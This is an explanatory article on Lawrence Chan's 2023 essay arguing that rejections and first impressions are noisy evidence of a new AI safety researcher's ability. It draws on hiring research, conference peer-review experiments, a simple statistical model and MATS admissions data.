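# Lawrence Chan's "Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy"

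## What is the post, and what prompted it?

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* is an essay by the AI alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, published on 5 February 2023 under the name LawrenceC. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Chan argues that people who want to work in AI safety read too much into rejections, discouraging remarks and their own doubts, which are poor measures of how good a researcher someone is or could become.

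The evaluations in the title are judgements of people. The title includes "(of new AI Safety researchers)" because "evaluations" in AI safety more often means tests of AI models. Noise is variation in a judgement that is unrelated to the ability being judged, such as when someone who wakes up slowly does worse in an early-morning interview.

Chan writes that it is hard to predict whether someone will do well at a job, and harder still to predict whether a newcomer could become a great AI safety researcher. He makes this point about applications, interviews and first impressions at conferences, and especially about people's judgements of themselves. Performance also depends on the setting, so a person who does poorly in one role may do well in a seemingly similar one. People also improve with effort. Chan concludes that readers should take a rejection or a spell of low confidence less seriously,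 try more things and be more ambitious.

On LessWrong, to "update" is to change one's estimate in response to evidence, and to over-update is to change it by more than the evidence warrants. Chan says newcomers over-update on bad news about themselves. This is true only if evaluations are noisy and newcomers treat them as if they were not. Chan bases the second claim on his conversations with newcomers, and he attributes their behavior mostly to fear.

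Chan spent about four hours on the post and labelled it another experiment in writing fast. An earlier one, *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, had come out about a month before and taken him about three hours. In it, he explained that he was frustrated with how slowly he wrote. He put both posts in a collection, *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, with a note that he had aimed much of the advice at "past Lawrence" and wouldn't take it too seriously. In the noisy-evaluations post, he names no studies of hiring and argues from what he had seen and experienced, including his own setbacks. An appendix adds the experience of three other researchers.

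### Chan's position in 2023

When he wrote the post, Chan worked on the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The team tested large language models and later became a separate organisation, METR. MATS's biography, *Lawrence Chan*, lists him there as of January 2023. Before that, according to METR's *Lawrence Chan*, he worked at Redwood Research on adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail) and mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour). He had also been a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. In the post he says that he sat on the board of FAR, another alignment organisation, had offers from other AI labs, and in the previous year had been involved in at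 least five papers he was proud of.

Lawrence Chan wrote the post when he was already working in AI safety. It was inspired by Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluations project at ARC. Soon after he wrote it, she let him add an account of her failed applications and the times she was nearly fired before she had that job.

Chan has since changed jobs, and his LessWrong profile, LawrenceC, lists his current employer as Cal OES, California's Office of Emergency Services. The state law SB 53 lets AI companies and the public report potential critical safety incidents to that office (Governor of California, 2025).

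### Getting into the field

Chan's post mentions three programmes for newcomers: SERI MATS, REMIX and MLAB.

SERI MATS, now called MATS, was a mentoring programme whose full name was the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ML Alignment Theory Scholars. Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022), in *SERI MATS Program*, opened applications for the winter cohort on 8 October 2022, with a deadline of 24 October. They offered research seminars, workshops, an academic community and an independent research project under an established alignment researcher. Applicants had to answer selection questions specific to the mentor they wanted, which the organisers warned could be hard. The announcement listed at least sixteen mentors, including Neel Nanda, Owain Evans, Richard Ngo and Barnes, up from six in the call for the previous round, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. The programme was growing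 quickly, but every scholar needed a mentor and mentors were scarce.

REMIX was a research sprint in mechanistic interpretability that Redwood Research ran in Berkeley, mostly in December 2022 and January 2023. Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 people. Participants worked on problems like those Redwood had recently studied, such as how a small language model identifies which of two people named in a sentence is the indirect object. Redwood told applicants that the subfield was small enough for them to make important discoveries, which made the programme attractive and presumably made rejection more painful.

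MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, was Redwood's earlier course in practical machine learning. Applicants took a coding test with a standard threshold for admission, though Barnes attended despite probably scoring below it. In the autumn of 2022, Redwood had no firm plans to run MLAB again.

These programmes mattered so much because the field was tiny. One estimate from about that time was that 300 or so people worked full-time on technical AI safety, while ICML, a single machine learning conference, drew 30,000 attendees in 2021. Newcomers therefore kept meeting the same senior people in different roles. Barnes, for example, mentored in both of the 2022 SERI MATS rounds, ran a research team and made hiring decisions for it. A student who fumbled a conversation with someone in that position could easily imagine the bad impression hurting a programme application and then a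 job application.

Rejected applicants also missed out on more than the training. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* advertised easy access to future collaborators and a social network in the alignment community, and anyone who missed the winter round had to wait for the summer one. Accepted scholars were still evaluated, and those in the summer 2023 cohort could continue for another four months only after a review by their mentor and by funders. The MATS team seems to have known how this affected people. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023) explains that since the winter of 2022–23 the team had employed support staff who were not involved in evaluation, so that scholars could get help with problems they would not take to their mentor.

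This is why one "no" could feel decisive. Scarcity makes a rejection more consequential but no more accurate as a measure of the person rejected, and it is easy to confuse consequence with accuracy.

### The people who gave up

Chan wrote the post because he had spoken to "a few people" who gave up on AI safety after being rejected by SERI MATS and REMIX, and to "far too many" who were too scared to apply for any technical research position after a single bad interaction with a top researcher at a conference. He says others gave up before anyone had judged them, because they had evaluated themselves in their heads and decided they weren't good enough.

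Chan does not say how many people this was, or what share of those rejected gave up. Nor does he know whether the ones who left would have made good researchers, which nobody could know unless they had tried. His conversations show that some people treated one or two weak signals as conclusive, but not how common this was, since newcomers who shrugged off a rejection and applied elsewhere had less reason to bring it up with him. He suitably calls it his "guess" that most people internalise negative evaluations too much. He also says that people should be free to give up whenever they want, so his objection is to their reason for giving up.

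### The writings he built on

Chan lists several related works at the top of the post. He doesn't explain how each one influenced it, but most of the influences are easy to trace.

Two of the works are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posed several of the early research problems in alignment. *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is a dialogue between Yudkowsky in 2010, when he was just starting a Harry Potter fan novel, and a sceptic named Pat Modesto. The younger Yudkowsky gives the novel about a one in ten chance of extraordinary success. Pat thinks one in a thousand would be generous and wants to know what feats of writing could justify the higher figure. Yudkowsky's character replies that Pat is "demanding to see my hero license", meaning that Pat expects people to have the standing to do something before they attempt it. He says he will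 try and see what happens, without claiming that he is bound to succeed. Chan gives much the same advice to applicants waiting for a senior researcher's approval.

The other, *Status Regulation and Anxious Underconfidence*, gave Chan his explanation for the over-updating. Anxious underconfidence is Yudkowsky's name for a fear of trying and failing that is out of proportion to the consequences of failure. His example is a would-be founder who had programmed in every previous job but still wanted to study for three months before facing anything like a Google interview. Yudkowsky suggested doing one interview to see how it went. Status regulation is his term for the urge to slap down anyone who claims more status than others grant them. Chan uses both ideas and adds self-handicapping, in which people who expect little of themselves have an excuse ready and can't be disappointed. He marks this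 part of the post as more speculative than the rest, but it matters to his case because, as he points out, if fear is driving the over-updating, someone talked out of one bad evaluation will only look for another.

Chan also lists "Modest Epistemology", which Yudkowsky attacks in both pieces. It is roughly the view that people should distrust their own judgement and expect to do about as well as others in their position usually do.

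*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022) has an angrier tone. A student about to drop out of Stanford wrote it in response to a post whose advice was, in effect, to estimate how good you are at alignment research and do something else if you fall below a cut-off. The student objected that people can improve, and that nobody should be very confident about what kind of researcher someone will become, even after watching them do research for a year.

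A comment under that post, written some months before Chan published his essay, contains much of his later argument. The commenter is almost certainly Chan, since the comment describes the same discouraging verdict at a 2015 workshop that he recounts in the essay. It gives four reasons to spend less time worrying about ability: people improve, people judge aptitude badly, aptitude depends on context, and trying is healthier than fretting. The commenter considers bad judgement the main factor and puts less weight on improvement than the student did. Another reader had just offered the best argument against this advice, writing that they were happier in an ordinary machine learning job and wished they had given up on AI safety earlier. The commenter sympathised, but would still rather see more people try and fail than tell people not to try.

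The last influence is Chan's own earlier post, *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, in which he warned new researchers against spending months on a plan without checking whether its parts work. Touching reality means getting concrete feedback on an idea, usually by running an experiment and less often by working out a formalism precise enough to prove new theorems in. He learned this after losing several months to a project built on Bayesian neural networks, a method he trusted because of impressive papers. A colleague later found that many such algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems.

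At the end of 2024, Chan said that post grew out of conversations in the second half of 2022 with MATS scholars, REMIX participants and other young people arriving in the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety. He met the people who took rejection so hard in the same circles. The post advises researchers to test research ideas early and with little effort, and he added in a footnote that this might be good advice for life in general, though he was less confident of that. The February post tries extending the advice to researchers' belief that they are not good enough, which it suggests they test in the same way.

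### What he left out

Chan limits his claims to AI research. He suspects they apply more widely but is much less sure of that, and he chose AI safety because he knows that field best. He does not think everyone should aim to be an AI safety researcher, and he says people who have found something else they are good at should probably keep doing it.

Chan means his explanation of the noise to hold even when everyone acts in good faith. He mentions that appearance, stereotypes and reputation affect first impressions, but he treats this as an unavoidable part of being human and accuses no one of discrimination. He also suspects that certain social dynamics in the Bay Area make newcomers' fear worse, but leaves that subject for a possible later post.

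In a footnote, Chan writes that people in the community also take positive evaluations of their peers "way too seriously", and visibly change their manner on hearing that someone has worked with a high-status person. He calls this very bad too but leaves it aside. Of the post's omissions, this one bears most on his argument because it follows from the same premise. A noisy evaluation can be too favourable as easily as too harsh, so a reader who discounts a rejection on Chan's grounds has the same reason to discount an acceptance.

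## Why would a rejection say so little about a new researcher?

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* covers four kinds of evaluation: applications (including interviews), first impressions, job performance and self-assessments. Chan gives four or five reasons to doubt each, nineteen in all, with a good deal of overlap. Most describe one of four problems: the evaluator has too little information, measures something other than research ability, sees the person in circumstances that affect the result, or measures a current level of ability that later changes.

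Chan calls all of this noise, but some of the causes last longer than others. A bad morning is temporary, while someone who interviews badly this month will probably do so next month too. This difference matters once a person has had several rejections.

### Applications and interviews

Chan's main complaint about applications is that reviewers see so little. Some reviewers get only a short form and a CV. Others also get an interview of 30 minutes or an hour, and even a work task or a day of on-site interviews gives them only a few hours of material. Reviewers don't spend long on this material either. In the first round of admissions to Berkeley's AI PhD programme, they are expected to take about 10 minutes per application.

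More time would help only up to a point. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda set applicants for a later MATS round a task of more than 12 hours to judge their potential and not just their record, but he still called the result "super noisy".

Reviewers may also be looking at the wrong things. Education, grades and publication counts are easy to see, but Chan considers them relatively weak indicators of research success. He thinks research depends heavily on qualities that are hard to document, such as motivation, project management and research taste (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing). Taste is especially hard to judge in a newcomer because almost everyone starts out with poor ideas and improves with practice.

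He cites no data for this, though a later analysis of admissions at MATS provides a good example. In three cohorts, applicants with higher scores on a coding test were more likely to get in, but among those who got in, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, most of whom did well on the test, so the test may still help screen out the weakest applicants.

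Circumstances add more variation. A candidate may be nervous, or may have just solved a problem much like one in the coding interview. A reviewer may happen to love or dislike the project an applicant chose to write about. Sometimes the decision has little to do with the applicant, because the organisation has run out of money or places, wants a different skill, or has a few exceptional candidates that round. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes being turned down after a decent interview as normal, since each mentor could take only a handful of people. Chan had also heard of a clerical error that led an organisation to reject a very qualified candidate, whom it later hired for the same job. Barnes confirmed that she knew of at least one such case and suspected there were others nobody had noticed.

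### First impressions

Chan trusts first impressions even less than applications. A few minutes of conversation reveal very little, and much of that concerns charm and confidence, which many top AI researchers lack. Explaining a research idea is also a separate skill, so a senior researcher may dismiss a sound idea because the newcomer framed it badly. A senior researcher who seems cold may also just be shy, busy or having a bad day.

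Chan also says that people who are pressed to judge someone often rely on base rates, the rates at which people in general succeed. Few newcomers become great researchers, so "you probably won't be a great researcher" is a safe answer for almost any of them. Someone who already knew the odds learns nothing about themselves from hearing it. The organiser who told Chan in 2015 that he was probably not good enough at maths for AI safety may have been doing this, though Chan doesn't say so.

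### Job performance

Chan grants that poor performance in a research job, or in a long work trial (a period of work used to decide whether to hire someone), is stronger evidence, because the evaluator has seen weeks or months of real work. He still thinks people read too much into it, mainly because research jobs with the same title can be very different. A research engineer at Anthropic needs different skills from one at Redwood Research, and an academic lab requires a different set again. Trouble at home, a poor relationship with a manager or an unsuitable team culture can also make a capable person's work worse. Organisations also let people go to save money, to reduce the load on managers or to change research direction.

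Chan applied these reasons to the last two years of his own PhD. His skills didn't suit academia particularly well, he was depressed, he was worse than usual at planning and getting things done, and he disliked the academic culture at Berkeley.

Barnes describes the same problem from a manager's perspective. She felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. How well people did seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. She would have liked to try everyone out in the conditions that suited them best, but rarely had the resources. She usually wanted to know how fast someone would grow, which is harder to assess than what they can do now. She was confused that some of the people she turned away had better technical skills than she thought she'd had at their age.

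Growth is the most hopeful of the four causes. Chan knew many people who went from little background in maths or computer science to novel research within a few years, mostly through self-study. But if everyone improved at the same rate, those ahead at the start would stay ahead, and an early evaluation would still rank people correctly. Growth makes the ranking unreliable only when people improve at different rates and their current level doesn't predict how fast they will improve. Some of the circumstances Chan lists can persist into a person's next job. Someone whose work suffers because of depression will probably keep struggling until it lifts, however able they are.

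### Self-assessment

Chan thinks people's assessments of themselves hold them back more than other people's assessments of them do. He has often been surprised when people didn't apply for jobs they were clearly qualified for, at organisations that would have liked to hire them.

Chan gives several reasons why newcomers misjudge themselves. The things they are good at tend to feel easy, so they don't count them as strengths. They know all their own failures but hear mostly about other people's successes, and they can't see that others also feel stupid when stuck on a problem. They often don't know what an employer wants or how willing it is to take on someone inexperienced. Mood and even hunger also affect how they rate themselves. Mood can raise or lower the estimate, but most of the other reasons lower it, so Chan is describing a bias towards underconfidence as well as noise.

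Chan claims that new researchers predict their own future performance badly, even though, as he admits, they know far more about themselves than any interviewer does. He says their predictions are often worse than a simple guess based on how similar people have done.

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, give him considerable support on accuracy. They combined 22 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) comparing how people rated their abilities with how they performed on tests, in courses or at work. The average correlation was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The figure was lower for the sort of work a new researcher does:

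| Kind of task or rating | Correlation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Highly complex task | 0.20 | 0.32 for simple tasks |
| Unfamiliar task | 0.26 | 0.32 for familiar tasks |
| Performance judged subjectively | 0.22 | 0.30 for objective tests |
| Broad self-rating ("I'm good at this kind of thing") | 0.18 | 0.28 for specific self-ratings |

Some of these comparisons rest on only two meta-analyses each. Complex work is also harder to score, which would lower the correlation even for people who knew themselves well. As Zell and Krizan point out, the figures don't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. They support Chan's claim that self-assessments are inaccurate, but not his claim that newcomers underrate themselves.

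One of Zell and Krizan's findings complicates Chan's advice to try things and see. People who rated themselves after doing a task were hardly more accurate than people who rated themselves beforehand (0.29 against 0.27). Zell and Krizan suggest that people with a low opinion of themselves find the same task harder, even when they do just as well at it. A newcomer who tries a research project and judges their ability by how it felt may therefore learn little about it. Feedback from someone else, or a result that can be checked, should be more useful.

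### How far should a rejection move an estimate?

A simple model helps here. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements of AI safety hiring.

Suppose applicants' research abilities and application scores each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ability is relative to other applicants, so 0 means an average applicant. The correlation between score and ability, r, is the validity of the application. If r is 0.5, differences in ability account for a quarter of the variation in scores. That figure is at least plausible, because in the MATS analysis, information from applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts.

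Someone who scores one standard deviation below average has an expected ability of r times their score, or −0.5 standard deviations, so they should lower their estimate of their ability by half as much as if they took the score at face value. Their ability has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.87, around that estimate, which leaves a 28% chance that they are better than the average applicant. On a second, equally noisy test, they could expect to score only 0.25 standard deviations below average. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores on a noisy measure to score closer to average the next time.

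Most applicants never see a score, however. They learn only that they fell below some cut-off, c, which is weaker evidence because the rejected group includes near misses as well as hopeless cases. The expected ability of a rejected applicant is

−r · φ(c) / Φ(c)

where Φ(c) is the share of applicants who score below the cut-off and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The results depend heavily on how many people get in:

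| Share accepted | Fall in expected ability, r = 0.5 | Fall with a perfect test | Chance that a rejected applicant is above average, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 48% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.35 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 33% |

The first row is the closest to MATS, which accepts about 4–7% of applicants. At that rate, a rejection should barely change anyone's estimate of an applicant's ability, and noise is only part of the reason. Even with a perfect test, a rejection would lower expected ability by just 0.11, because the average applicant rejected by a programme that rejects 95% of them is close to the average of the whole pool. Chan mentions strong competition as one reason among many, but in this model it reduces the information in a rejection more than noise does. A rejection from a course that accepts half its applicants should lower the estimate much more.

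Noise affects the best applicants most. Everyone in the true top 5% would get a place if the test were perfect, but about three quarters of them are rejected when test scores correlate with true ability at r = 0.5.

### What the model does not excuse

Repeated low scores are stronger evidence of low ability than a single one. If four evaluators make independent errors, the average of their scores has a correlation of 0.76 with ability, compared with 0.5 for a single score. Someone who scores one standard deviation below average all four times has an expected ability 1.14 standard deviations below average and only about a 4% chance of being above average.

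But evaluators often make the same errors, and then four scores contain less information than they seem to. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average score's correlation with ability falls to 0.59, and the same person has a 19% chance of being above average. Scott Emmons, a PhD student at CHAI when Chan wrote the post, had been rejected for an internship there and, in the final round, for one at the trading firm Jane Street. He attributed both rejections to not standing out in interviews that require solving problems on the spot. If he was right, the second rejection added little information to the first.

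Shared errors may now be more common at MATS. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, the summer 2026 cohort was the first with a centralised review of applications. A mistake in a central review can affect an applicant's chances with several mentors at once.

Four rejections are also weaker evidence than four low scores, and how much they show depends on how selective each programme was. If each programme takes 5% of applicants and the errors are independent, four rejections lower expected ability by about 0.18. If each takes half, they lower it by about 1.1.

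In the same model, about three quarters of the people admitted to the 5% programme are not in the true top 5%, so admission doesn't prove exceptional ability. It is still far better evidence than a rejection because so few people are admitted, and it raises expected ability by about 1.03.

An applicant picked at random has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%, and a rejection lowers that only to about 4%. Chan's argument gives people a reason to keep roughly the estimate they had before they applied, but it doesn't encourage someone whose estimate was low for good reasons.

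### Why people might over-update anyway

If rejections contain so little information, it is odd that people give up over them. Chan tentatively suggests that people who think the work is important but doubt that they can contribute avoid finding out for certain because they are afraid. He doubts that most of them do this consciously, and guesses that the habit comes from status regulation or many small flinches from unpleasant experiences.

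Chan calls part of this self-handicapping, but he seems to confuse it with defensive pessimism. *Associations between Profiles of Self-Esteem and Achievement Goals*, a study of university students, distinguishes the two. A self-handicapper creates an obstacle, real or invented, to blame for failure, such as leaving an application until the last night. A defensive pessimist sets expectations so low that failure can't hurt, and often works hard and succeeds. Chan's remark that people with low enough expectations are never disappointed fits defensive pessimism better. Self-handicapping is the riskier of the two. *Parental educational anxiety and adolescents' academic self-handicapping* cites a meta-analysis of 80 samples in which students who self-handicapped more tended to have lower grades, although low grades may also give students more reason to make excuses.

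Experiments on how people learn about their own abilities are more directly relevant to over-updating. In *Negativity-bias in forming beliefs about own abilities* (Müller-Pinzler, Czekalla and colleagues, 2019), participants estimated things such as the weights of animals and received made-up feedback on their performance. They changed their expectations more after bad news than after good news, especially if they had low self-esteem, but did not show this bias when judging another person. Earlier studies had found the opposite for traits such as IQ, which people think of as hard to change. Müller-Pinzler and colleagues suggest that people give bad news more weight when they believe they can improve, since it shows them where to put in effort. Newcomers to research are in much the same position.

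Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, ran a version of the task with 64 students. The typical learning rate, roughly how much of the gap between expectation and feedback the students closed, was 0.24 after bad news and 0.11 after good. In some rounds the students were told that a computer might have altered their results, and when they believed it had, they adjusted only about half as much. People who see another possible cause take the result less to heart, which is close to what Chan hopes for when he advises against assuming that every rejection means "I'm bad".

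To show that people over-update on bad news, researchers need a standard for how far beliefs should move, because people can give bad news more weight than good news without giving it too much. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) compared people's beliefs about their own ability with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a belief. Participants changed their beliefs too little after both good and bad news, and gave more weight to the good news. This is evidence against Chan's claim as a general rule, though newcomers to AI safety may be different. The study does support his claim about avoidance. Many participants did not want to receive information about their ability, and lower confidence made people more likely to avoid it.

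In *Do Women Give Up Competing More Easily?*, Buser and Yuan (2019) studied pupils who failed to reach the second round of the Dutch Math Olympiad. Girls who missed out were less likely to compete again a year later, but boys were not. Both had the same setback, so failing to qualify can't by itself explain who gave up.

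## What evidence shows that evaluators misjudge new researchers?

Chan's reasons for distrusting evaluations are plausible, but they don't establish how often evaluators misjudge people. His evidence is his own history, short accounts from Barnes and Emmons, and one small dataset. Research on peer review and hiring gives firmer numbers, and MATS's admissions records allow a partial test within AI safety.

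### Researchers who had early setbacks

Chan avoided science and maths subjects in high school and couldn't code when he started university. In 2015 the organiser of a rationality workshop told him that he was probably not good enough at maths to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI turned him down for internships in 2017 and 2018, both times without an interview. Reviewers harshly criticised the first draft of his first paper, which he calls mediocre.

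Barnes had more setbacks than he did. She found her computer science degree very hard, and she spent most of a research internship stuck on a bug that she had introduced at the start and mistaken for an algorithmic problem. She concluded that technical research didn't suit her. No big technology company gave her an internship interview. An AI lab chose not to extend her fixed-term role and instead offered her a very junior job as an operations assistant. There was talk at an AI lab of firing her because people weren't excited about her work, and twice a manager chose not to keep working with her. She went on to run ARC's evaluations project and then METR.

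Like Emmons's rejection by CHAI, these cases prove that early failure doesn't rule out success, as Chan concludes. He also doesn't think they are unusual, but they can't show how often people recover from such setbacks. All three accounts come from people who did, and someone with the same record who left the field in 2018 would not have contributed to the appendix.

The cases of Barnes and Chan are also weaker evidence of misjudgement than they first appear. Barnes's internship did go badly and Chan's draft was mediocre, so the people who judged that work may have been right about it. The mistake was to infer from it what the person could do later, and after the internship Barnes herself made that inference. The workshop organiser did make a forecast about Chan, but qualified it with "probably", and a single success doesn't refute that.

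Barnes's doubts about her hiring decisions as a manager don't depend on her own success. But she could rarely find out how the people she turned down would have done, so her doubts don't show how often she was wrong.

### Sixty people, rated twice

The post's only dataset comes from an anonymous senior researcher in AGI safety, who listed people they had met before 2021 who were then junior or new to the field. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed when they met, then rated how promising each currently seemed, often after looking up what the person had done since. The published figures cover 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety when they met the researcher.

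The ratings were on a 10-point scale, and most fell between 5 and 8. They rose by 0.05 points on average, so the researcher had not generally underrated newcomers. The standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, which is large relative to the three-point range of most ratings.

The people the researcher first rated highest mostly stayed promising or slipped a little. Low first ratings changed much more and tended to rise. The two people the researcher now considered most promising had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher concluded that they were "pretty bad at identifying great people from a single meeting".

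Much of this pattern is regression to the mean, as the researcher recognised. The people at the top of the list will have had better luck than average in the first meeting, and those at the bottom worse, so the top ratings tend to fall and the bottom ones to rise even if nobody has changed.

The same thing happens in reverse, so the two people with the highest ratings now probably had less impressive first ratings. Still, a "below average" first rating for one of the best two people out of 60 is a large error.

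The figures don't show how noisy the first impressions were. Suppose the first and current ratings both have a standard deviation of s and their correlation is r. The variance of the change is then 2s²(1 − r). Setting this equal to 1.37², or about 1.88, gives

r = 1 − 0.94/s²

The researcher didn't report s, the standard deviation of the ratings, and the correlation r depends heavily on it. If s is 1, r is 0.06 and the first meeting was almost worthless as a guide. If s is 1.5, r is 0.58, which would be very good for a single conversation. The remark that most ratings fell between 5 and 8 is consistent with either value, since for a bell curve centred on 6.5, about 87% of ratings would fall in that range if s were 1 and about 68% if it were 1.5.

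The data have other weaknesses. They come from one rater, who guessed the first ratings years later. Knowing how someone turned out can bias the memory of a first meeting and make the original judgement look more accurate than it was, while forgetting adds error and makes it look less accurate. Some people will also have changed. If a newcomer deserved a 5 in 2019 and an 8 in 2023, the first rating counts as a mistake here, even though both ratings were right. Error and growth are both reasons for a newcomer who is wondering whether to continue not to treat a first impression as final, but only error would mean that the evaluator had misjudged them.

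### Two committees, the same papers

One way to separate error from growth is to have two sets of evaluators judge the same thing at the same time. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has done this with papers. In 2014 its programme chairs sent a random 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* gives the results for the 166 papers that went through the whole process:

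| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Had they accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%, so they agreed considerably more often than chance would predict. But each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

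For an author, a rejection was much weaker evidence than an acceptance. Committee 2 accepted 27% of all papers, 18% of those committee 1 rejected, and 51% of those committee 1 accepted. The simple model of applications has the same imbalance for the same reason.

The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and rerunning the process would again have changed about half of the accepted list. The paper also suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

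Chan gives some peer-review stories of his own in a footnote. The preprint server arXiv twice rejected Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. An updated version then earned a spotlight, a mark of distinction, at the conference ICLR. Chan also knew of several papers that one conference rejected and the next chose for a talk. Redwood's paper on adversarial training received initial scores of 3, 5 and 9. That spread is good evidence of noise, since all three reviewers judged the same submission. The other stories are less clear evidence because authors often improve a paper before resubmitting it.

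These results are about papers, and it isn't clear how far they apply to people. Conference reviewers read finished work, while someone reviewing a newcomer's application has to predict future work, which should be harder. But applicants may differ from one another more than submitted papers do, and larger differences are easier to spot. Agreement between two committees also doesn't show that they are right, since both could be making the same mistake.

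### How well hiring methods predict performance

Psychologists have spent decades comparing how candidates do in selection tests with how they later do in the job. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, reanalysed this research and concluded that most methods predict performance considerably less well than people had thought. A follow-up by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, sets their estimates beside those of a very widely cited 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter:

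| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

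In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a set standard. This method is the best on the list, but it accounts for only about 18% of the differences in job performance (0.42 squared). Unstructured interviews account for about 4%. They are the closest method on the list to a chat with a senior researcher at a conference, so Chan seems right to trust first impressions least. The estimates already allow for errors in employers' ratings of performance, so those errors can't explain why the estimates are low.

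The 2022 estimates are controversial because of how Sackett and colleagues treated range restriction. Employers hire people who do well in selection, so a study of employees covers a narrow range of scores and tends to understate how well a test works on all applicants. Earlier researchers scaled their results up to compensate. Sackett and colleagues point out that the scaling factors came from studies of applicants, whereas about 80% of the studies being scaled tested existing employees. Employers had usually hired those people without using the test being studied, so the range was probably only slightly narrowed and the scaling too large.

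Ones and Viswesvaran defend corrections in studies of existing employees in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. Sackett and colleagues accept that the effect can be large there, but only if the test closely resembles the employer's original hiring criteria and the employer hired no more than about one applicant in ten. They consider it implausible that the typical study met both conditions. The debate continued in 2025 with *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"* by Bobko, Roth and colleagues.

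Chan's case doesn't depend on which estimates are right. Even the highest of the older ones, a validity of 0.54 for work samples, leaves about 71% of the variance in performance unexplained. But these figures are for single methods, and employers can combine several. With the new estimates, six common methods together reach a validity of 0.61. A rejection after a careful process with several good components is therefore stronger evidence than a rejection after one interview.

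This research covers jobs of every kind, and its findings apply less clearly to new researchers. Work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already have the skills rather than those who will learn them after they start. Sackett and colleagues could not tell whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced candidates as for experienced ones. Their list also leaves out work trials lasting weeks or months, the kind Barnes found hard to interpret.

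### Application data and mentors' ratings at MATS

The closest thing to a direct test in AI safety is a set of unsigned analyses of MATS's records, dated 10 May 2026 and hosted outside MATS's website. They were meant to guide selection for the autumn 2026 cohort. Several compare what MATS knew about applicants with how mentors later rated the ones it admitted. Mentors rated them on skill in their research area, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission.

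The estimates that application data explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' scores come from MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. They are based on only 57, 67 and 55 fellows, and a statistical model fits some of the noise in samples that small. The application data included education, a coding test score, background experience and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for things such as research independence. With that many features and 55 fellows, even meaningless data would appear to explain roughly 15% of the variation. The earliest cohort had fewer features, and its 8% is about what chance would produce. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

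Range restriction works in the other direction, and it is severe at MATS. The programme's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. If test scores correlate with ability at 0.5 among all applicants, and a programme uses the test alone to pick the top 5%, the correlation among those picked would be only about 0.2.

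Because MATS accepted a larger share of applicants in summer 2022, the rejections that prompted Chan's post were probably more informative than a MATS rejection is now, though still far from conclusive. In the same simple model, a rejection lowers an applicant's expected ability by 0.27 standard deviations if the programme takes 33% of applicants, and by 0.05 if it takes 5%.

The coding test shows how selection can distort the results. In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, an admitted applicant had a 70–78% chance of outscoring a rejected one, depending on the cohort. Among admitted fellows, however, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analysis treats this as significant evidence against using the test to score applicants. But fellows who got in despite a poor score presumably had other strengths that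 impressed reviewers, and those strengths would also have raised their mentors' ratings. This could hide a real benefit of the test, or even make the correlation negative.

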